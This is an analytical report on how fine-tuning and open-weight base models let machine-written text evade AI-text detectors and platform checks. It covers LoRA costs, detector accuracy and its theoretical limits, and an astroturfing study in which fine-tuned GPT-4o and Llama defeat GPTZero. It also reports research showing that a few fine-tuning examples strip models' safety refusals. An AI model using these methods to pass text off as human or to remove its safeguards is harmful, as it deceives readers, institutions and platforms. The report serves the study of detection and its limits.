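# Fine-tuning, open-weight models and the control of machine-written text that passes as human

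## Fine-tuning, open weights and how machine-written text is recognised

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Their writing is fairly recognisable, and several companies sell detectors, software that estimates whether a model wrote a given text. Retraining a model on new examples changes how it writes, sometimes so much that readers, detectors or the checks on online platforms take its output for human work. Evasive text is model-written text that they fail to recognise.

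Two developments let people outside the AI companies retrain models. Some companies began to sell retraining as a service, which they run on their own computers. Some published their models' weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training, for anyone to download. The supplier, meaning the organisation that develops a model or offers access to it, has some power to limit or monitor use in either case, but much less once the weights are public.

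### From base model to chat model

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit. Most companies keep their training recipes private. In the first stage, pretraining, the model is trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of web pages, academic papers and other text. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. A shorter stage follows on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and general knowledge, then another on long documents. The result is a base model, which only continues text. If it is given a question, it may answer, or it may add four more questions, as if the text were an exam paper.

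Post-training turns the base model into a chat model, which follows instructions and refuses some requests. OpenAI's researchers set the pattern with GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They first trained the model to reproduce good answers. Next, people compared pairs of outputs, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output people would prefer. Finally, the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and the researchers trained the language model to get higher scores. Olmo 3 uses a later version of this method, in which the model learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers and then from tasks whose answers a program can check.

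Post-training takes up little of a model's training time but changes its writing a lot. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 trained for roughly 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, with about 47 days spent on the base model and 9 on everything after it. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) had the smaller Olmo 3 models from each stage answer every prompt sixteen times, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The two finished chat versions kept 38% and 34% of the base model's diversity. On story prompts, an AI judge preferred the chat models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but sixteen of the chat models' stories amounted to only about 2.6 distinct ones, against 6.9 for the base model. The stories became more alike even though their vocabulary became more varied. The study measured variety rather than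 detectability, but it seems likely that a model whose writing varies so little is easier to recognise.

### What fine-tuning changes, and why it became cheap

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It uses the same arithmetic as pretraining, so each example raises the probability of the words it contains. A chat model trained on a thousand of one person's emails drifts towards that person's word choices, sentence lengths and sign-offs, but learns few new facts.

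Doing this to every parameter is expensive. For GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, put the memory needed for training at 1.2 terabytes, and each customised copy took up as much room as the original, 350 gigabytes. Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. A model consists largely of matrices, big tables of numbers. LoRA replaces a matrix W₀, with d rows and k columns, by

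W₀ + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is very small, sometimes 1 or 2. Training touches only A and B. Since B starts at zero, the model begins exactly as it was. A square matrix of GPT-3's width, 12,288, holds about 151 million numbers; with r = 4, A and B together hold 98,304. Hu and colleagues applied the correction to only some of the matrices, and the file to be saved shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Training memory fell to 350 gigabytes. That was still a lot of hardware, and Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, cut it further by compressing the frozen weights to four bits per number. They could then fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. Their best model took 24 hours.

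SiliconANGLE (2025), covering a commercial LoRA service called Tinker, wrote that LoRA often gives lower quality than full fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret*, published by Tinker's owner, Thinking Machines, reports experiments in which LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets with about two-thirds of the computation, provided the correction covered all the model's layers. Correcting only the attention layers, which relate words to one another, as Hu and colleagues had done, worked less well. LoRA also fell behind when the dataset held more information than A and B could store. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in these results, but Dettmers and colleagues, then at the University of Washington, also found no loss on the tasks they tried.

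One person's style is well within that limit. Thinking Machines uses the rules of thumb that a network can store about two bits per parameter and that ordinary text carries about one bit per token. The smallest possible LoRA correction for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million parameters, so it could store about 6 million tokens. A long novel has perhaps 200,000 tokens. The estimate is crude because the two-bit figure comes from artificial data and very long training, but it leaves a thirtyfold margin.

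### Three kinds of access

Most of what a supplier can do depends on how people get access to its model. A customer can send prompts to a model on the supplier's computers, or have the supplier fine-tune a model there and then prompt the result (hosted fine-tuning). With an open-weight model, the user holds the weights and can run the model on any suitable machine.

| Access | What the supplier can see | What it can refuse | What it can withdraw |
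|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting a hosted model | Every request and every answer | A customer, a request or an answer | The account, or the model itself |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The same, plus the training examples | Also a training file or a finished custom model | Also the custom model, or the whole service |
| Holding the weights | At most who downloaded them | Publication, beforehand; some downloads, if it vets users | Nothing that people have already downloaded |

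These are powers and not habits. How much a company logs, and for how long, depends on its terms and on whether anyone looks.

LoRA helps explain why hosted fine-tuning became a business. One server can keep the original model in memory along with many customers' small corrections to it, and no customer receives the weights. A supplier can also end such a service, as OpenAI chose to do with its own.

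A supplier's power to refuse training data is a weaker control than it looks. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) summarises experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the company's fine-tuning service, and on Meta's open-weight Llama-2-Chat. Training on ten openly harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service, made the models comply with most harmful requests. The researchers also wrote examples that only trained the model to be more obliging, which content filters did not flag. Between 10 and 100 of these had the same effect. Even popular, innocent datasets weakened the refusals somewhat. The models are old now and suppliers may screen better than they did, but a filter that looks for harmful examples will always have trouble with ones that look harmless.

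The brief concludes that hosted fine-tuning makes closed models nearly as risky as open ones. That holds for refusals, but less well for the other two columns of the table, because a supplier that finds abuse on its own servers can stop it. The UK's AI Security Institute observes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that once weights are published, users can strip out the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the model. A licence may forbid a use, but the developer cannot see what happens on somebody else's machine.

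Tinker and similar services are a middle case. They fine-tune open-weight models on their own computers, so the host, rather than the model's developer, sees the training data. A host can turn a customer away, but the customer can then try another host or rent a GPU.

### How detectors work

The older detectors rely on word probabilities. Run a text through any language model and record how probable the model found each word, given the words before it. The average of the logarithms,

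(1/n) Σ log p(wordᵢ | earlier words),

is higher when the text is more predictable. Chat models tend to choose probable words, and people wander more, so a high value points to a machine. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) includes this method among its comparisons, with Meta's LLaMA-3-8B as the scoring model, beside a refinement that uses two related models. The refinement sets the surprise in the text against the surprise that the pair of models would lead one to expect there, which helps with odd subjects, where even a machine's words look improbable. Both methods depend on the writing model behaving much like the scoring models. Fine-tuning can loosen that resemblance.

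A trained classifier is a neural network that has learned from examples of human and machine text to tell the two apart. Two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, work this way. Pangram's makers pair human samples with closely matching model-written ones, so that the network cannot succeed by learning which subjects people write about. The weak point of trained classifiers is coverage, since they learn only from the machine text their makers thought to generate.

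General chat models can now detect machine-written text too. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), the best closed models matched trained detectors when simply asked to judge a text. They mislabelled almost no human writers' work as machine-written, though errors rose on newer texts. Watermarking differs because the supplier has to build a statistical pattern into the model's word choices.

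Two numbers describe how well a detector does. The detection rate is the share of machine-written texts that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. On a balanced test, half human and half machine, accuracy follows from them:

accuracy = (detection rate + 100% − false positive rate) / 2

A detector that flags every text catches all the machine-written ones, but on a test split evenly between human and machine text its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. A detection rate is therefore of little use without the rate of false positives. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compares three commercial detectors with an open-source one. According to BFI, the University of Chicago institute that published the working paper, the open-source detector misclassified up to 78% of human text, while the error rates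 of Pangram, a commercial detector, were close to zero.

Commercial detectors are now very good at recognising ordinary chatbot prose. Epoch AI, a research group, tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 495 human passages from before ChatGPT's release and on text that models wrote from a basic prompt. The Decoder reported that none of the detectors missed more than 0.7% of the machine text. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages as machine-written, while Originality.ai flagged 19 (3.8%). *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports a much larger check, in which Pangram flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period.

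Suppose a university receives 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by models. A detector with Originality.ai's 3.8% false positive rate and a near-perfect detection rate would flag about 99 of the machine-written essays and 34 of the 900 honest ones, so about a quarter of the accused students would be innocent. Users can raise the threshold for an accusation to reduce these errors, but they then miss more machine text. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also found in its own tests that Originality.ai caught more machine text but raised more false alarms.

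A detector's accuracy also depends on how it is used and on the text it is given. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found low false positive rates for GPTZero and Pangram on single essays, but much higher ones when the verdict "mixed" also counted as AI use. The rates rose again when the analysis pooled several essays by one applicant. If the false positive rate is 1% per essay and errors are independent, someone who submits five essays has a nearly 5% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. Short texts are also harder to classify, and all three commercial detectors lost accuracy below 50 words, according to Chicago Booth's account of Jabarian and Imas's work. Detection is harder in languages other than English too. In the study of web pages, Pangram detected 71% of the machine text in a non-English benchmark, and an open detector detected 36%.

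### Evading refusals and evading detection

Getting a model to write what its supplier forbids is a different problem from getting text that nobody recognises as machine-written, though people often confuse the two. An open-weight model that someone has altered to stop it declining harmful requests, known as a model without refusals, may explain how to make a weapon in flat prose typical of a chatbot. A student who trains a model on their own old essays to imitate their style asks only for 600 words on *Macbeth*, which no supplier would refuse to write.

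The Stanford experiments measured the first kind of evasion but did not establish whether anyone would have recognised the output as machine-written. The difference matters for supplier controls because a filter that searches training files for harmful content will not flag a folder of somebody's blog posts. Text can also evade detection without fine-tuning. In Epoch AI's test, detection rates dropped sharply when models received samples of an author's writing and imitated the style.

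A single model can both write in the style it was trained for and refuse fewer requests. If fine-tuning on innocent datasets weakens refusals, a customer who trains a model only for style may also make it more compliant without intending to. A propagandist might want these properties together, and would need to make sure the model had both.

### Why people want a personal style, and what can go wrong

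Most reasons for wanting a model with a particular voice are ordinary. A novelist wants drafts that do not need rewriting line by line, a firm wants letters in its house style, and someone who answers forty emails a day wants the replies to sound like their own writing. Some groups need to alter and keep the model itself. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them. A hospital or law firm that runs a model privately also keeps its documents in the building.

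The harms arise when readers rely on text being written by a person and it wasn't. A university reads an admissions essay to learn how the applicant thinks and writes, and text that evades detection makes the fraud hard to prove. Product reviews and comments on a public consultation carry weight because each is supposed to represent a person, so one operator with a model can fake public support. Readers also discount propaganda less when it seems to come from a neighbour or a local newspaper.

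Nobody knows how much machine-written text goes unnoticed. The study of admissions essays could not estimate how many machine-written essays its detectors missed, because there was no independent record of which applicants had used AI. Any count that relies on detectors has the same problem, because text that evades them is counted as human-written.

### How far open-weight models trail

Withholding the weights of the best models is a weaker control because open-weight models are only slightly behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap on 3 December 2026 by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a general capability index. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Laboratories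 may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, using its own index, put the average at four months for the first part of 2026, and its *Open-weight models* page lists a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of October. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. One possible reason is that developers can tune their models to public tests, in which case Raschka's figure of three months may somewhat understate the lag.

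It hardly matters which figure is right for evasive text, because even a model with ten-month-old weights is more capable than the task requires. These indexes measure skills such as mathematics and programming, and their hardest tasks require far more capability than a passable essay or forum post.

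## Base models that detectors take for human writers

Commercial detectors rarely miss ordinary chatbot prose, but they judge most base-model text to be human. Xu, Zhong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University showed this in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026). They took 256 passages by people and 256 by language models, mostly news, encyclopaedia entries, book text and scientific abstracts, and cut each one to its first sentence. The base and chat versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B each continued every opening. GPTZero and Pangram then scored only the continuations.

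GPTZero and Pangram each give a probability that a person wrote the text. After human-written openings, the Llama base model's continuations averaged 96.7% human on GPTZero and 98.8% on Pangram, while the chat version's averaged 30.3% and 17.1%. The gaps were similar for Qwen, and for both models after machine-written openings, although human openings raised the scores slightly. An average probability limits the share of texts that can pass or fail, but doesn't give the exact share. If the average is 98.8%, at most 2.4% of the texts can have scored below 50%.

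Anyone can repeat this at little cost. Both models are free to download, and at two bytes per parameter an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end gaming graphics card. The user needs no account, and no supplier sees the text. Xu and colleagues used about 300 GPU-hours and $200 of OpenAI's services for their whole project, which went well beyond this test. The detectors would have cost about $11,000 at list prices, but GPTZero and Pangram gave the team research access.

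The main obstacle to using a base model is that it only continues text, so it may not answer the essay question or keep to the facts. Researchers have built rewriting tools that exploit detectors' tendency to mistake base-model text for human writing.

### What assistant training leaves behind

Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to how the two versions are trained. Pretraining on mostly human-written text makes a model write more like people, and the detectors seem to respond to the habits that assistant training adds afterwards. Pangram gives a similar explanation on its blog. In *How does Pangram work?*, Aerts (2026) writes that assistant models have to be clear and helpful, and that such preferences are very hard to suppress once training has ingrained them.

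In a more direct test of this explanation, Xu and colleagues trained the chat versions further on educational web pages, using ordinary next-word prediction and no detector. The models regained much of the human-likeness they had lost in assistant training. Their size and architecture stayed the same, so the difference must come from the training.

Whoever controls the last stage of training therefore largely controls the trace. The supplier controls that stage for a hosted model, while anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can control it for an open-weight model. Xu and colleagues' rewriting method worked on open-weight models but failed on a model they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

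The detectors' makers may have trained them on little or no base-model text, which would also explain the high scores. GPTZero lists the model families it keeps up with, including ChatGPT, Gemini, LLaMA and Claude, without distinguishing base versions from chat versions. *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (Dhingra and Pruthi, 2026) reports that Pangram treats base-model text as outside its detector's scope. The scores therefore show how two products score this text, but they are weaker evidence that it is close to human writing.

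### What studies of style found

Linguists have compared base and chat models without using detectors. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, had models continue human texts in many genres and compared the results with how the human authors had continued them. They counted grammatical and lexical features and combined them into a few dimensions, such as how narrative a text is. A Llama 3.1 base model matched human style in English best overall. An old OpenAI base model, davinci-002, also did very well, even on a dimension where most newer models failed. The study suggests that this is because davinci-002 had no assistant training and was the last tested model trained on data free of other models' output.

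Base models did not always match human style well, though. GPT-3.5 Turbo in its text-continuation mode did so when it sampled words at random according to their probabilities, but came second to last when it always took the most probable word. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which describes the texts behind the benchmark, reports base models "generally performing better" and all the models doing worse in Czech than in English.

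*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart et al., 2024) also found that Llama's base models used grammatical features at rates closer to human rates than the chat versions did. This evidence is useful because it comes from a separate group with its own texts.

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) offers some contrary evidence. It compared four base models with their chat versions on a measure of stylistic divergence, found no statistically significant increase, and concluded that assistant training does not make the divergence worse. Its numbers do not support so firm a conclusion. The measure rose in three of the four pairs, and for a small Olmo model it went from 8 to 105. With so much variation within each pair, the test could easily have missed a real effect. For Llama-3.1-8B, however, the measure fell slightly, from 12.4 to 10.6, which is some evidence against the idea that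 assistant training always moves a model away from human style.

*The Last Fingerprint* (2026) also found that assistant training can remove formatting habits as well as add them. Ten essays by the base version of Llama 3.1 8B contained four em dashes and 28 pieces of markdown, the plain-text code for headings, bold type and lists. The chat version's ten essays had no em dashes and five pieces of markdown. This is a small sample from one model, but it is a good reason to distrust any single tell. A classifier that weighs thousands of features together may still separate the two versions easily.

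Together, the studies make it likely that base models write more like people than chat models do, with some exceptions. None of them shows that base-model text is indistinguishable from human writing.

### A limit on every detector

How much a better detector could achieve depends on how far the two kinds of text really differ. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that every detector obeys

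AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at each threshold. The area under it equals the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

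TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two sources are. It is the largest difference, over all sets of possible texts, between the probability that the model's text falls in the set and the probability that a person's text does. TV is 0 if the model writes exactly as people do, and 1 if no text could have come from both.

The proof is short. The texts that a detector flags form one such set, so its detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. If the false positive rate is x, the detection rate is therefore at most x + TV, and of course never more than 1. The best possible curve starts at a height of TV, climbs in a straight line until it reaches 1, and then stays flat. The only area missing from the full square is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so the area under the curve is

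1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With TV = 0.5 the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. With TV = 0.1 it is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, hardly better than guessing. Detectors are even more limited in practice, because a university can't tolerate many false accusations. If it allows a false positive rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than 51% of the machine texts when TV = 0.5, or 11% when TV = 0.1.

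Sadasivan and colleagues also estimated TV for several models and found that it shrank as the models improved, so they expected detection to become harder. This has not happened for chat models. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false positive rate of 0.0041% and a miss rate of 0.34%, which is possible only if TV was at least 0.996 on the texts tested. The theorem is correct, but it limits detectors only when human and machine writing overlap, and assistant training has kept chatbot prose very different from human prose.

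Base models might be different. A detector's success proves that TV is large, but the low detection rates for base models don't prove that their TV is small, because a poor detector can fail even when TV is large.

### More text from the same source

Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the bound is much less discouraging for anyone who has more than one text from the same source. The relevant TV is then the distance between whole collections of texts, which approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow. Enough samples can therefore distinguish a model from human writers, however similar the two are, provided they are not identical.

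Suppose a feature occurs in 55% of a model's texts and 45% of people's, and the texts differ in no other way, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.1. With a single text, the best possible accuracy on a balanced test is 55%. With 100 independent texts from the same source, a detector that counts how many have the feature is right about 84% of the time, and with 400 it is right about 98% of the time. A long text also helps because each passage adds evidence, but passages from one text resemble each other, so they add less than separate texts would.

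Pooling texts is more useful to a social media platform, which may have a thousand posts from one account, than to a teacher, who usually has one essay. The method assumes that the texts share a source, so an operator can weaken the evidence by mixing in human writing or using several models. The detector also has to combine the evidence from all the texts. Accusing someone because one text out of many was flagged multiplies the false positives, as happened with the pooled admissions essays.

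*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) reviews a finding that human writers differed more from each other than any of them differed from a language model, as if the model were an average writer. This suggests that a platform might look for similarity across accounts. Several hundred accounts that all write like the same average person would be odd, even if each post passed as human on its own.

### Newer detectors

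Pangram 4 came out in July 2026, two months after Xu and colleagues published their results. Glickenhaus and colleagues say in their abstract that it is better at handling unfamiliar kinds of text and attempts at evasion, but they do not mention base models there. Dhingra and Pruthi tested it on base models in September. They gave six models the same 30 prompts, which an AI agent had written for an earlier experiment, and submitted one continuation per prompt from each model. The continuations were typically about 250 words long. The table counts the texts that Pangram 4 labelled as AI-written or mixed.

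| Base model | Developer | Texts flagged, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Alibaba | 14 |
| Llama 3 8B | Meta | 10 |
| Olmo 2 7B | Allen Institute for AI | 8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Google | 5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 3 |
| Olmo 2 32B | Allen Institute for AI | 1 |

In all, Pangram 4 flagged 41 of 180 texts, or 23%. It flagged nearly all the stories and health answers that a current chat model, Claude Opus 5, wrote in the same study. It also flagged a third of the Llama texts, more than the May scores suggested it would, so the new version may have improved somewhat. However, the prompts were different and had been written by an AI, and in Xu and colleagues' test, AI-written prompts made continuations look slightly less human.

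The larger models did better at passing as human. With only 30 texts each, the gap between the two Gemma models could easily be due to chance, but the gap between the two Olmo models probably isn't. If the pattern holds, it fits Sadasivan and colleagues' expectation that better models come closer to human writing, at least for models without assistant training.

By November Pangram had reached version 4.1, which wrongly flagged no human documents and caught 96.7% of the fully machine-written ones in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026). That detection rate is a little below the one the company reports for version 4 in its own tests. These results do not show that version 4.1 can recognise text from base models.

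Dhingra and Pruthi urge detector makers to add base-model text to their training data. This would probably help, since some base models are easier to catch than others and a classifier could learn their quirks. But where base-model and human writing overlap, a detector can catch more machine text only by wrongly flagging more human writing, and Pangram markets its detector largely on its low rate of such errors. Leaving base models out of scope may be a sensible commercial choice, but a university that buys the detector should know about it.

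### What withholding base weights would achieve

A developer that releases open-weight models can publish the chat version and withhold the base version. This would not affect the models in the table, which anyone can already download. They include the Olmo 2 model that Pangram flagged only once in 30 attempts.

Withholding the base version would not fully protect new models either. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, further training on ordinary web pages brought back much of what assistant training had removed. They also cite gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released only as a finished chat model. In August 2025 the researcher Jack Morris announced a base-like version, which Morris had made by fine-tuning the published weights on pretraining data with LoRA. OpenAI's decision added a step that takes some skill and computing time, which will put off casual users but not determined ones, who can also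 download somebody else's result.

Restricting access to base weights would also make research harder. Xu and colleagues needed the weights to discover that detectors mistake base models for human writers, and Karouzos and colleagues needed them to measure how post-training narrows a model's range. Detector makers would need them too if they decided to cover base models.

Dhingra and Pruthi write that the developers of leading models release the pretrained, or base, version less and less often. Public base versions exist for Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3 and the Allen Institute's Olmo models. The evidence for the newest generation is thinner. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user wyattearp offers *Gemma-4-E4B-text-base*, a text-only adaptation of a Gemma 4 base model, which suggests that Google has continued to publish base models.

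Base models are also becoming harder to distinguish from chat models. Developers now mix large amounts of machine-written text into pretraining, including question-and-answer material they once kept for the assistant stage. Dhingra and Pruthi suspect that this is why Pangram flagged Qwen3 more often than any other base model. Future base models may therefore be easier to recognise even if nobody designs them to be, but anyone who has kept a copy of an older one can still use it.

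## Social media posts from fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama

Base models often pass as human, but they don't reliably do what a user asks. Fine-tuning a chat model on human writing can remove much of the trace left by assistant training while the model still follows instructions. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) measured this effect on social media posts in *When Detection Fails*. They fine-tuned two of OpenAI's models through the company's hosted service and two of Meta's open-weight models on a rented GPU. They used the same collection of posts for all four, so the study directly compares hosted and open-weight fine-tuning.

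The researchers work for the National Research Council Canada, and the Canadian Department of National Defence paid for the project. The researchers were worried about astroturfing, in which one operator invents a crowd of supporters or opponents. An astroturfed post may contain nothing false, so platforms can't rely on fact-checking to expose it and have to work out whether a real person is behind it.

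### Four models and 11,000 human posts

The team took 11,000 human posts from Twitter (now X), 1,000 on each of eleven contentious topics, including abortion, Brexit, COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. All date from before March 2022, so hardly any can have come from a language model. GPT-4o summarised the topic and stance of each post, and every model then wrote a new post from the summary. The human and machine posts therefore covered the same topics, so a detector could not tell them apart by topic alone. For other sets, the unmodified models paraphrased the human posts or wrote variations on them. The models produced 505,159 posts in total.

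The four chat models were GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers fine-tuned each one twice, once on 800 and once on 2,000 ordinary tweets from 2019 about random subjects. The training did not reward the models for fooling a detector.

They then tested detection in two ways. First, they trained a classifier on posts by people and posts by the same model it would have to detect, usually 6,000 of each. No real defender has that advantage, so the result is close to a best case. Second, they used existing detectors, including GPTZero, without modification. The table gives accuracy on balanced sets before and after fine-tuning on 2,000 posts.

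| Model | Where fine-tuned | Cost | Trained classifier | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI's service | $26.11 | 99.9% → 71.6% | 94.5% → 49.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI's service | $3.13 | 99.7% → 74.1% | 97.1% → 49.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | Rented GPU | $0.30 | 99.2% → 80.3% | 91.2% → 49.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Rented GPU | $0.07 | 99.0% → 83.8% | 82.2% → 49.8% |

On the fine-tuned models GPTZero did no better than guessing: it flagged their posts about as often as it flagged people's.

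The trained classifier is less useful than its 71.6% accuracy suggests. When the researchers allowed it to flag only 1% of human posts, it caught every post by the unmodified GPT-4o but only 12.9% of those by the fine-tuned version. For Llama-3-8B, fine-tuning cut the detection rate from 100% to 26.9%. Most of the decline came from the first 800 training posts, which lowered accuracy on GPT-4o to 72.3%.

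Fine-tuning changed several easily visible features of the posts. The unmodified GPT-4o used many emojis and wrote about 210 characters per post on average, compared with 140 for people. The researchers measured such differences as the chance that a random machine post has more of a feature than a random human post, minus the chance that it has less. This effect size runs from −1 to 1. After fine-tuning, it fell from 0.92 to 0.05 for emojis and from 0.60 to 0.08 for length. The fine-tuned models also swore again, at about the human rate.

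Prompting alone also reduced detection a fair amount. When the unmodified GPT-4o was given a human post to write variations on, the trained classifier still reached 86.7%, but GPTZero reached only 62.3%. The human example in the prompt accounted for about 70% of the drop for GPTZero. Fine-tuning made its biggest difference against the trained classifier, which was the stronger detector, and the fine-tuned model didn't need a human example when generating posts.

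The fine-tuned models invented unconvincing links and @-mentions, so the researchers deleted all links and @-mentions from both human and machine posts, assuming a real operator would deal with them separately. Deleting them makes the models look somewhat more evasive than they were. With links and @-mentions included, the classifier's accuracy on the fine-tuned GPT-4o was 79.2%.

### Human readers

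The researchers also paid 250 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to sort tweets into human and machine. Each person saw thirty tweets, including two that were obviously machine-written, one of which began by saying that its writer was an AI assistant. The researchers discarded all answers from the 94 people who labelled at least one of these two as human. The remaining participants were right 61.2% of the time when the machine posts came from the unmodified GPT-4o and 53.9% when they came from the version trained on 2,000 posts. Participants said they looked for formal language, correct grammar, emojis and hashtags, which helped a little with the unmodified model but misled them with the trained one.

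Readers were already poor at telling machine-written posts from human ones, so fine-tuning could reduce their accuracy only slightly. They have not improved since. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), participants recognised 67.3% of human posts but only 43.0% of posts that a model had altered, an average of about 55%. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Gemma 3, neither fine-tuned for the purpose. The altered posts began as human writing, which makes the task harder, but the result suggests that an operator who only wants to fool readers hardly needs fine-tuning.

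### Why detectors trained on sibling models helped little

A platform trying to detect posts from an unknown fine-tuned model has no labelled examples of its writing. It can instead fine-tune a similar model and train a detector on that model's output. Dawkins and colleagues tested this approach under favourable conditions, since they fine-tuned all their models on the same collection of tweets.

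In tests on text from Llama-3.2-1B fine-tuned on 800 posts, a classifier trained on that model's output was 86.4% accurate. Accuracy was 78.2% for a classifier trained on output from the version fine-tuned on 2,000 posts, and 56.1% for one trained on output from the unmodified Llama. For GPT-4o fine-tuned on 2,000 posts, accuracy was 71.9% when the classifier was trained on that model's output, 69.4% with output from its other fine-tuned version, and 50.5% with output from the unmodified model.

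Dawkins and colleagues conclude that detection with these methods isn't feasible without the exact model. Their figures support a slightly less pessimistic conclusion. A sibling's output is much better training material than the unmodified model's, and for GPT-4o, using it instead of the exact model's output lowers accuracy by only 2.5 points. But even perfect training material gives a weak detector. If a classifier with 69.4% accuracy is equally likely to mislabel human and machine posts, it wrongly flags about three in ten human posts.

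Detectors that rely on word probabilities did worse. The best of them, Fast-DetectGPT, reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.82 on the fine-tuned Llamas when the model that wrote the posts also scored them. With a sibling model as the scorer, the AUROC was 0.64 to 0.74, and in three of four cases the unmodified Llama was a better scorer than the sibling. Only OpenAI holds the weights of the GPT-4o fine-tuned on 2,000 posts, and no available scorer got above 0.534 on that model's output.

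The likely reason is that assistant training makes chat models resemble one another, and fine-tuning removes much of what they share. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a classifier trained only on ChatGPT's answers recognised answers from five unmodified open-weight models that were not in its training data, with an AUROC of at least 0.976, provided the kind of question stayed the same. After fine-tuning, what remains is mostly small quirks that depend on which examples a model was trained on and how many, so a classifier trained on a sibling model partly learns that sibling's quirks.

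This favours whoever owns a private fine-tuned model. The owner can generate any number of examples, while a defender must collect thousands of posts already known to come from the model. If a defender managed it, the owner could train a replacement for at most $26. Building a separate detector for each model doesn't solve the problem either. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) did this for 21 models and treated a text as human only if no detector flagged it, but calls running a text through more than 700,000 detectors unreasonable. False accusations would also add up, as they did with the pooled admissions essays. If 700 detectors each wrongly flagged one human text in a thousand, independently of the others, together they would flag about half of all human texts.

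### Hosted and open-weight fine-tuning compared

GPT-4o produced the posts that were hardest to detect, probably because of its size and not because it is hosted. In both families the larger model was harder to detect, and GPT-4o is almost certainly the largest of the four models. Fine-tuning it cost 87 times as much as fine-tuning Llama-3-8B and lowered the trained classifier's accuracy by a further nine points. The extra spending made no difference against GPTZero, which did no better than chance on posts from any of the fine-tuned models.

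Almost anyone could afford and manage either kind of fine-tuning. OpenAI's customers could upload a file on a web page and start the training without programming. Fine-tuning the Llama models took some code and a subscription to Google Colab, which provides GPUs over the internet, but many online tutorials explain the process. The cheapest run cost three cents and took ten minutes, and the longest took about three hours.

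OpenAI screened the training data, but the tweets were harmless and passed its moderation filter. Meta could not screen the data used to fine-tune Llama. Both models' refusals were also a control, and the unmodified models sometimes declined to write about a topic. Dawkins and colleagues report that refusals happened mainly before fine-tuning, which fits the Stanford finding that even harmless training data makes models less likely to refuse.

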